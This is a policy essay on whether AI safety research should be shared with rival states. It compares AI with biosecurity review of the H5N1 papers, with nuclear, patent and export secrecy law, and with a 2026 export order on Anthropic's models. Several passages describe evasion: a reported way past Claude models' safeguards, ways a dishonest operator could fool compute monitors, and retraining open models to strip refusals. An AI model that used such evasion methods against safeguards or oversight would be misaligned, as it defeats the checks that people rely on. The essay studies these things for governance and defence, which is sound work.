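The best-known case in biological review came before any of these rules existed. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that passed directly from poultry to people in a deadly outbreak in Hong Kong in 1997, with no sign that it spread between people. By 2011, two laboratories with American government funding had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Such experiments may help scientists predict how a virus could change in nature.

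Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin combined the gene for an H5N1 surface protein with other genes from an H1N1 flu virus. The hybrid spread among ferrets in respiratory droplets but killed none of them, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands altered an H5N1 virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air.

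Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts who advise the US government, reviewed both. In December 2011 it recommended withholding key details, fearing that someone could use them to make and release a highly dangerous virus (CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*). Flu researchers responded to the dispute in January 2012 by suspending experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible or harmful. The suspension lasted a year, until 40 leading researchers declared it over (CIDRAP News' *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*).

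The authors gave the board more data and revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, said the board had considered clearer manuscripts, the views of more influenza experts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and security information (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *NIH Statement*, 2012). The board concluded that the revised papers did "not appear to provide information that would immediately enable misuse" (statement relayed by KFF, a health policy organisation). It also thought that knowing the mutations could help countries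 watch for dangerous strains in nature. The health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Judging research after it is finished

The board reviewed different manuscripts and had new evidence in March, so its reversal does not show that it was careless in December. Nobody can tell how much of the change came from the new evidence rather than from members reconsidering their earlier view. But a government that had followed the December recommendation and never asked for another review would have withheld details that the same experts judged fit to publish in March.

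Even with the extra evidence, the experts disagreed about Fouchier's paper. There are 153 ways to pick two of the 18 voters. In 66 of those pairs both people voted to publish, and in 15 both voted against, so the chance that two voters picked at random agreed was

(66 + 15)/153 = 53%

The reviewers were unanimous on Kawaoka's paper but split on Fouchier's, though both papers described H5N1 viruses that spread between ferrets. If a single reviewer had judged each paper, there would have been a one-in-three chance of a different decision on Fouchier's.

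The late review also left the board with few options. By December 2011 the viruses existed, and the researchers, their colleagues and the journals' referees knew the methods. The board could recommend printing the details or cutting them, but it was too late to redesign or cancel the experiment. The funders could have considered those options years earlier, but they would have had to guess whether the virus would spread between ferrets and how harmful it would be if it did.

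Reviewers of AI safety techniques face the same choice between judging early and judging late. Since 2012, reviewers in biology have handled this by assessing a project both before it starts and while it runs.

### The rules since 2012

The government issued its first dual-use policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting on the bird flu papers. It has changed the rules repeatedly since.

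| Date | Measure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First dual-use policy | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins, reviewed by funding agencies |
| September 2014 | Policy for institutions | The same lists, with a first review at the researcher's institution |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Experiments expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or transmissible |
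| 2017 | Framework for pandemic pathogens | Proposals likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Both earlier categories, with longer lists |
| May 2025 | Executive order | A new funding pause and an instruction to revise or replace the 2024 policy |
| July 2026 | Current policy | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent |

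The 2014 pause applied to *gain-of-function* experiments, which give an organism a new or stronger trait. Most such experiments are harmless, so the government had to specify which ones it was concerned about. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced its framework for reviewing individual proposals.

The 2024 policy tried to combine the separate rules. COGR, an association of American research universities, complained that it "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review and puts substantial new burdens on researchers and their institutions. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research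 and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The delay mattered because the order also suspended funding for research that might be dangerous. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the pause affected 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The pause also stopped some antibody work that had no direct connection to making a pathogen more dangerous.

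Officials and scientists disagree about whether the new policy is clearer. ASPR, HHS's preparedness agency, describes it as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will complicate matters. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that in practice it could turn out too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. The American Society for Microbiology's chief strategy officer objected more strongly, arguing for spending on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease (CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,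 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

The text itself causes some confusion because its main table prohibits funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but a footnote tells reviewers to weigh the possible harm against the benefit of new medicines. A vaccine researcher could reasonably wonder whether a large enough benefit would take a project out of the prohibited category.

In late November 2026 the system was still incomplete. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, advised institutions to keep watching for agency guidance. Different sections of the policy set different deadlines for that guidance, one of 120 days, which passed on 17 November, and one of 180 days, which falls in mid-January 2027. Research that NIH had already flagged was to stay on hold until the agency set its own requirements.

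### How well the reviews have worked

There is little evidence about how well this system works. Under the 2017 framework, HHS had reviewed only three proposals by January 2023, all referred by NIH (The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*). ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* describes two projects that had passed scientific peer review in 2013. The 2014 pause stopped their gain-of-function work, and the funding agency did not refer them for the new review until 2018. The reviewers found both acceptable, with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks.

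Three proposals in about five years could mean that few scientists wanted to do such dangerous work, or that agencies failed to refer some proposals for review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a reason to suspect missed cases. A proposal needed review if officials "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. In January 2023, GAO's *High-Risk Research* recommended that HHS develop and document a standard for that phrase. Without one, two officials could read the same proposal and disagree about whether to refer it.

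HHS had not acted on this recommendation by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Its record on biosafety generally looks better, since HHS and other departments had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO made over a decade. The same audit criticised HHS for telling other officials, but not the public, how many higher-risk projects there were and what measures were taken to control them.

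A less neutral source suggests that informal review can be lax. U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning group, obtained emails about an NIH committee that considered coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in 2016, during the funding pause. Its article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* claims that members discussed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions and let the project through. The group has long criticised this kind of research, and one committee's decision is poor evidence about how other committees work.

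Nobody seems to have given the same biology proposals to separate groups of reviewers and compared their classifications. The vote on Fouchier's paper is the closest thing to such a test. There is therefore less evidence about how reliable biological review is than about how accurate AI researchers' predictions are, since a few experiments have scored those predictions.

Reviewers have been weighing the risks of dual-use research against its benefits for years without much evidence of the size of either. When GAO searched for literature from 2019 to 2024 on the outcomes of the most worrying gain-of-function research, it found 11 relevant sources, seven of them commentaries. Experts broadly agreed that the work could be dangerous but disagreed about how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

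The 2026 policy could provide some of the missing data. Its board may randomly audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers say their work falls outside the rules. If researchers signed 4,000 such statements in a year and the board audited 1,000 and found five wrong, the best estimate would be 20 wrong statements in total. The public could then compare the number of missed projects with the number of referrals. This works only if the auditors are more reliable than the researchers.

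### Applying the system to AI safety research

Much of this procedure would suit AI research. A laboratory could ask a researcher to sign a spillover estimate before a project starts, have a committee with no stake in the project check it, and repeat the check when the results change. A deadline for reviewers would keep difficult cases from stalling, and random audits would catch some of the techniques that researchers had wrongly called harmless. The reviews of the two virus projects had no deadline, and a delay as long as theirs, starting when OpenAI announced GPT-2, would have lasted until about the release of ChatGPT.

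Enforcement would be harder for AI safety research. The US government enforces its biology rules by threatening to withdraw federal funding, and it acknowledges in its 2026 policy that stopping dangerous privately funded work will require new legislation. The leading AI companies pay for most of their own safety research, so a government would need a new law, or conditions in its contracts with them, to make the same process compulsory.

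Defining the hazard is a bigger difficulty. Biologists can list dangerous agents because the danger belongs to particular organisms, which most laboratories never handle. AI has no such list, since RLHF can be applied to any language model, harmless or dangerous. A government could copy the 2026 approach and list outcomes instead, such as cheaper training, better reasoning or better instruction-following. But customers want models that reason well and do what they ask, whereas very few patients benefit from a virus that spreads faster. A ban on funding any technique with a substantial risk of improving general ability would cover most of post-training. Even in biology, where the outcomes are far more specific than "general ability", the shift away from lists of agents drew complaints about vague wording.

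The biological approach fits one part of AI safety research well, namely tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. These tests contain a specific hazard, and a biologist can say which questions and answers are too sensitive to release. But that hazard is separate from capability spillover.

The board that reviewed the bird flu papers asked whether a paper would immediately enable misuse. Anthropic's induction-head paper would have passed that test, because its effect on AI design took months and depended on other researchers inventing something new. RLHF would have passed too, because ChatGPT started a race between companies without anyone misusing RLHF.

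Biology reviewers also ask what any malicious reader could do with a result, not how much a particular rival would gain from it. Their decades of experience with pathogens are therefore little help in estimating a rival's gain, which the spillover test requires.

The 2026 policy does address rival states, but much more crudely. It bars federal funding for life science research in "countries of concern", which according to Huxiu include China, and for research abroad by institutions or people on an official list. Reviewers don't estimate what the foreign partner would learn. The policy exempts purely computational biology unless one of these partners takes part. A similar rule for AI would be easy to apply, but it would block joint tests of a model's safeguards along with joint work on training a better model. It would also rule out some of the cooperation that Bessent described in November.

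## Secrecy orders, classification and export controls

The biology rules bind only scientists and institutions that take federal money. To keep a privately funded result from a rival, a government needs laws that bind everyone else. The United States has several such laws, written mostly with bombs, ciphers and machine tools in mind.

| Tool | When it applies | AI safety research it could catch | What escapes it |
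|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Information concerns nuclear weapons or their fuel | Tests of whether a model can help design a warhead | Almost everything else |
| Ordinary classification | An official decides that disclosure would damage national security | Work by or for government agencies | Research that companies do for themselves |
| Patent secrecy order | A defence agency objects to a patent application | Methods that a developer tries to patent | Papers, code and trade secrets |
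| Export licence | Someone sends controlled technology abroad or reveals it to a foreign national | Unpublished code, data and know-how | Anything already public |

### Nuclear information and the Progressive case

Most secrets begin when an official decides to classify something. But under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is *Restricted Data* as soon as it exists, and it stays secret until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In theory, a physicist who works out a warhead design on her own, without seeing any government documents, may not publish it.

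The government tested this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had written an article for it on how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had relied on public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. The Energy Department replied that the article contained Restricted Data, regardless of where he had found the information.

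In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war. An official who reasons this way will stop nearly anything, because a large enough disaster seems to justify a ban even when it is very unlikely.

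The injunction lasted six months. A researcher helping the defence found a report on hydrogen bombs, which staff had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that set out much the same ideas as Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day, so no appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. By suing, officials had also confirmed to foreign weapons designers that Morland was broadly right.

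For AI, the law matters mainly to people who test models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. A tester who gets a correct design detail from a model may have created Restricted Data, which she could not lawfully send to a Chinese colleague, or even to an American colleague who lacks clearance. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* suggests that an open model's weights might be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from them. If a model is closed and its filters work, perhaps only its outputs would be born secret.

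Agencies can work around the rule. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, gave Anthropic a list of warning signs in a form the company's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for questions about nuclear weapons.

A secrecy law can protect documents well even when nobody assesses what the technology will lead to. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* describes how GE Hitachi applied in 2009 to build the first commercial plant for enriching uranium with lasers. A profitable plant might have inspired other countries to develop the method, and a small laser plant could be hard to detect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered only how the company would protect classified details, and it granted the licence in 2012. GE Hitachi's own assessment of whether the plant would help nuclear weapons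 spread was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

No secrecy law would have caught ChatGPT's demonstration effect either.

### Patents and the review of cryptography papers

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets a defence agency ask the Patent Office to keep an invention secret. An inventor who publishes or discusses it anyway risks up to two years in prison. An order lasts a year, agencies can renew it, and several thousand are usually in force. But the orders bind only people who have applied for a patent, and most AI safety researchers post their papers without applying for one.

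Two secrecy orders caused an outcry in 1978. One covered an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. The government withdrew both orders within months.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was worried about cryptography in general because good encryption protects whoever uses it, including foreign governments whose messages the agency wanted to read. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The next year an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that papers at its coming conference might break arms export rules.

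To settle the conflict, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group that included both academics and the NSA. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary review:

1. An author sends the NSA a manuscript before publishing it.
2. The agency reads it promptly and explains any objection as far as secrecy allows.
3. If they disagree, a committee of five gives advice. The NSA's director picks two members, and the president's science adviser picks three from names that the council puts forward.
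4. The author decides whether to publish.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraints unnecessary. Some researchers sent the agency their papers, and it objected to few of them. But foreign cryptographers had no reason to take part, and Americans could stop whenever they liked.

The weakness of a voluntary system became obvious in 1989. Xerox showed the NSA a paper on fast ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, got a copy and posted it online. By the 1990s few cryptographers were sending papers for review, and the government was relying on export controls on encryption software instead. It largely stopped restricting published encryption code in 2000, after courts had begun to treat source code as speech.

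The review had some features that the AI schemes lack, including a named reader and a committee for disputes. It did not last, partly because nobody could stop a single person with a copy from distributing it. A single lenient laboratory poses the same problem for the AI schemes. AI safety research is already more international than cryptography was in 1981.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by the physicist Dale Corson examined how much the Soviet Union was gaining from American science. The panel found that the Soviets had acquired a great deal of American technology, but that very little of it came from open research compared with spying and legal and illegal purchases of equipment. It recommended leaving most research open and classifying the clearly dangerous part.

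For a narrow grey area, the panel would accept restrictions short of classification, but only if four conditions all held:

- The field is moving fast, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- The technology has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
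- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel's conditions come close to a spillover test, and the last one also considers what the rival would gain beyond what it could get elsewhere. RLHF in 2020 would have met the first condition and arguably the second. It would not have met the third, because nobody expected a military benefit and the eventual effect was commercial. It probably would not have met the fourth either, because researchers at DeepMind in London had helped invent it and published openly. The conditions would therefore have left RLHF unrestricted.

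President Reagan made the panel's main idea official policy in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defines *fundamental research* as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, unlike proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency should classify the work, and it should consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. The Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001.

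NSDD-189 gives agencies a choice between open and classified, which spares researchers from vague intermediate categories. But it leaves gaps for AI safety. It concerns federally funded research, while much of the work on frontier models is private. The classification order that President Obama signed in 2009 covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't ordinarily classify a dangerous training method that a company discovers with its own money. NSDD-189 also leaves existing statutes in place, so export law still applies.

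### Why publishing is easier than sharing privately

The Export Administration Regulations cover technology and software that have civilian as well as military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. The regulations exempt anything that is *published*, meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. They also exempt fundamental research that its authors intend to publish, if they have not accepted limits on publication for proprietary or security reasons.

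If an American laboratory builds a monitor for AI agents and posts the code on a public website, export regulations no longer cover that code. Emailing the same code privately to a company in Beijing, however, is an export. The laboratory may also export the code without sending anything abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a *deemed export* to that person's country.

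Most ordinary software can be exported to most customers without a licence, but some recipients are subject to stricter rules. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, on its Entity List, so an American company needs a licence to send it almost anything the regulations cover. The laboratory would need permission to email its monitor to Zhipu, but not to post the monitor online, where Zhipu could download it.

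There are good reasons for the exemption. Secrecy does little once everyone can read something, American law strongly protects publication, and science depends on it. But when a technique would be safer in one foreign company's hands than in everyone's, the exemption still encourages a laboratory to publish it, because only the private transfer requires a licence.

Screening can also weaken the exemption. If American and Chinese researchers agree to hold back part of a joint study for security reasons, their work may no longer legally count as fundamental research, and their unpublished exchanges could need licences. A government that wanted such projects would have to license them in advance or write an exception. The rules for technical standards provide a precedent. Since 2022, they have let companies release some less sensitive technology to firms on the Entity List while drafting a standard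 together.

Just Security points out that frontier models can probably generate technical information that export law already controls. The record of dangerous answers that a laboratory needs to train a filter may therefore contain controlled material, even if the filter's design does not.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which for the first time required licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 300 times the computing used to train GPT-3. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that the rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights still outweighed the risks.

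The rule would have done little about capability spillover from safety research. It would have stopped a company from privately sending a finished model to China, including any changes RLHF had made to it, but the company could still have published the training method.

Companies never had to comply, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement did not repeal the rule, although many accounts, including the Harvard Law Review essay, describe it as a repeal. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) shows that a year later Commerce had still not completed the steps needed to remove the rule. The control on weights remained in the regulations, unenforced, until a new regulation deleted it on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim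 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

### The order against Anthropic's models

Before deleting the control on weights, Commerce briefly imposed a much broader one on a single company. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that the order came after researchers found a way past the models' safeguards that exposed their full hacking ability, and an American company warned senior officials. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

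Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order on Mythos. According to Digital Policy Alert, the order ended on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable.

Safety researchers routinely look for ways past a model's safeguards. In this case, one such finding led to two products being taken off the market, and the order at first covered the company's foreign staff, some of whom presumably worked on safety. Another tester might now hesitate to report a similar flaw.

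Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security notes that BIS has often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment, but never one this broad. This letter was new because it treated use of a model as an export, even though a user who sends a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. It adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

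The government's best reply is that users can copy a model by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule does not cover the machine-readable form of an ordinary program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation can be much easier than that reconstruction, which weakens the comparison. Still, if the possibility of copying were enough to make something an export, almost any use of a hosted model by a foreigner would count as one.

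The answer affects one promising way to share safety tools. Acton describes how Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, supplies its uranium centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as "black boxes", so the operators never learn the secret design. An American laboratory could likewise run its monitor on its own servers and let a Chinese developer send in its agents' commands to be checked. The developer would get protection without the code, though it would have to reveal what its agents were doing. This service would not have been an export under the older BIS opinions, but it might be under the reasoning of the June order.

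### American rules at the end of 2026

The November regulation that removed the control on weights also tightened the controls on chips. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from evading the existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China.

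The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. A joint safety project might need far fewer, but the regulation adds up the computing that a data centre provides to all its Chinese customers, so a small project in a busy data centre could fall under it.

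The US government has also set up a review of models before release. Semafor reports that the government asks leading laboratories to submit their most powerful models 30 days before launch, under a framework it does not plan to publish. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company might need special permission before Chinese or even British officials could test its model.

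At the end of 2026, the United States controlled chips by published rule and handled models through private letters and an unpublished framework. It had no specific rule for safety techniques. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) observes that export controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still work if applied at the right points, but accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

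Requiring a licence to publish weights might also raise the constitutional question that the Progressive case left open. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. A paper describing a safety technique is much more clearly speech, so a law requiring permission to publish one would be harder to defend.

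### China's controls on exporting technology

A Chinese laboratory that wants to share a safety technique has to obey its own government's rules, which include a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, Beijing gained a say in the sale by adding several AI technologies to the restricted list, including personalised recommendation and some ways of analysing speech and text.

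In China, an exporter of restricted technology needs preliminary approval from the provincial commerce authorities before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreign partner, and then a licence for the signed contract. A laboratory whose safety tool used restricted speech technology could therefore break the rules by discussing detailed terms with an American partner before getting that approval. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, separately covers goods, technology and data with military uses. Chinese rules on sending data abroad could also apply to a safety dataset made from real users' requests.

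In China, as in the United States, publishing research is likely to meet fewer legal obstacles than sharing it privately with another company. The controls on rare-earth technology that Beijing announced in October 2025, and suspended within weeks, exempted public knowledge and basic scientific research. DeepSeek has published its reinforcement learning algorithm and released its models' weights, so American developers can use both. Either government could also block a private exchange between an American and a Chinese company.

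### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Two American companies had to make a disclosure decision of this kind in 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

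Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December weaknesses concerned cryptography in use, although the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

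None of the older legal tools clearly required this caution. The companies made the discoveries themselves, so ordinary classification would not normally apply, and they did not need to file a patent. Export law would have restricted a private message to a foreign laboratory but exempted a public paper. The statement describes consultation with officials and mentions no legal order. The government's process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws that its own agencies know about does not govern when a company may publish.

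As a result, the announcement was untidy. The NSA urged a faster move to new encryption on 2 December, three days before the companies explained their part. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their message. A procedure agreed beforehand could have set who would speak and when. It could also have brought in someone independent, as the 1981 review did with its committee. The NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it has mixed motives when advising on how long a weakness should stay secret.

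The spillover test would have been a poor guide here. The cryptographic weaknesses would pass it, as would a list of weak points in a power grid, although sending either to a rival would be reckless. The methods might not pass, because a technique for getting a model to find new mathematics could be useful well beyond cryptography.

It is unclear how long secrecy will help. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third could do the same, and the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But even a short delay is useful to defenders, because they can already switch to the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.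 Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

The companies and the government recommended the new standards publicly, which gave rivals the remedy without revealing the attack. Anyone can adopt the standards, including a Chinese bank.

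## Applying the test to actual safety techniques

No American law requires anyone to estimate how much a safety technique would strengthen a rival. A government that wants such an estimate needs its own procedure, which could have six steps.

1. Write down exactly what the rival would receive, then go through the six routes by which a safety technique can raise capabilities and note how each might apply.
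2. Measure what can be measured. Compare models with and without the technique on capability benchmarks, at more than one size, and ask customers which they prefer.
3. Estimate how soon the rival would find, copy or buy the technique anyway.
4. Choose the least revealing form of sharing that still makes the rival's systems safer.
5. Before release, record the probability of a large spillover, with an outcome that others can check and a date.
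6. Score the forecast on that date.

The government decides whether to share the research after the fourth step, and it still needs a separate security review to check for secrets and backdoors. Applying the procedure to three published techniques shows how much the procedure can determine.

### Attesting how much computing a training run used

If two states agree to limit the size of training runs, each needs to check the other's data centres without learning how the other trains its models.

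One method is compute accounting. The operator declares its jobs, an inspector checks a sample, and they compare the total with what the chips could have done. If little computing is left over, there was no room for a secret training run. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat operations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may actually take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest operator could claim repeats that never happened and use the time for something else.

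An electricity meter outside the operator's control is a weak second check. The energy an operation needs varies with the data, the voltage and the number format, all of which the operator chooses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. Under the strictest conditions considered, it fell to 0.059.

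A power meter is better at recognising training than at measuring it, because large training runs alternate between computing and communication about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in simulated data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but in small-scale tests it required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model.

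Other methods keep a record of the computation. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's software stores a short fingerprint of the model at every update, and a checker replays a few updates chosen at random. For a model with two billion parameters, this made training take up to 1.19 times as long and use up to 1.11 times as much memory. The public certificate does not reveal the training method.

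Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that sits on the cables into a data centre. It computes *hashes*, short codes that change if the data change but do not reveal the data, and sends only those to the inspector. The inspector can later challenge some of them, and the operator then has to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator misreports one record in 1,000, the chance that 3,200 random challenges catch it is

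1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ = 96%

The design does not require both sides to trust the same processor. It is only a specification so far, and the team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

Much of this technology is immature. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes a working prototype that attests training on an Nvidia H100, and the attestation itself takes about a second. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial, though narrowing, gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six largely independent layers of checking, three technical and three based on people, such as whistleblowers. They think the technical layers can probably be circumvented until much more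 research is done.

None of these methods improves a model, so comparing a model before and after would show no capability gain and perhaps a slight loss from the extra work. Bucknall and colleagues also think that attesting to the computing used in a training run probably has no bearing on frontier capabilities. There are two small exceptions. Liu and Sharma hope their certificates will help machine-learning research more broadly by making claims easier to check. Inspectors also need to predict how efficiently a cluster can run a given job, which the cluster's operator would like to know too.

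At the fourth step, the least revealing form of a verification tool that is still useful is the complete design, because a rival will not rely on a tool it can't examine. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open, with rewards for finding flaws, because a partner might otherwise plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. The security review is harder than the spillover test, since inspectors inside a data centre could learn about its hardware and weaknesses.

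### Filtering dangerous biology from training data

Anyone can retrain a model with public weights to remove its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a model could withstand such retraining if its original training data excluded dangerous material. The researchers came from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

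The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology, such as "pathogen", and passes any document with fewer than two of them. This clears about 92% of the text. A small language model then reads the remaining documents and rejects those that look dangerous. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stronger version skips the second stage and drops every document that the first one flags.

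The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. They measured biological knowledge with questions from WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice questions, so the team removed questions that models could guess.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, the team then trained the models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas existing safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

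Filtered models still did well on questions about dangerous information when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

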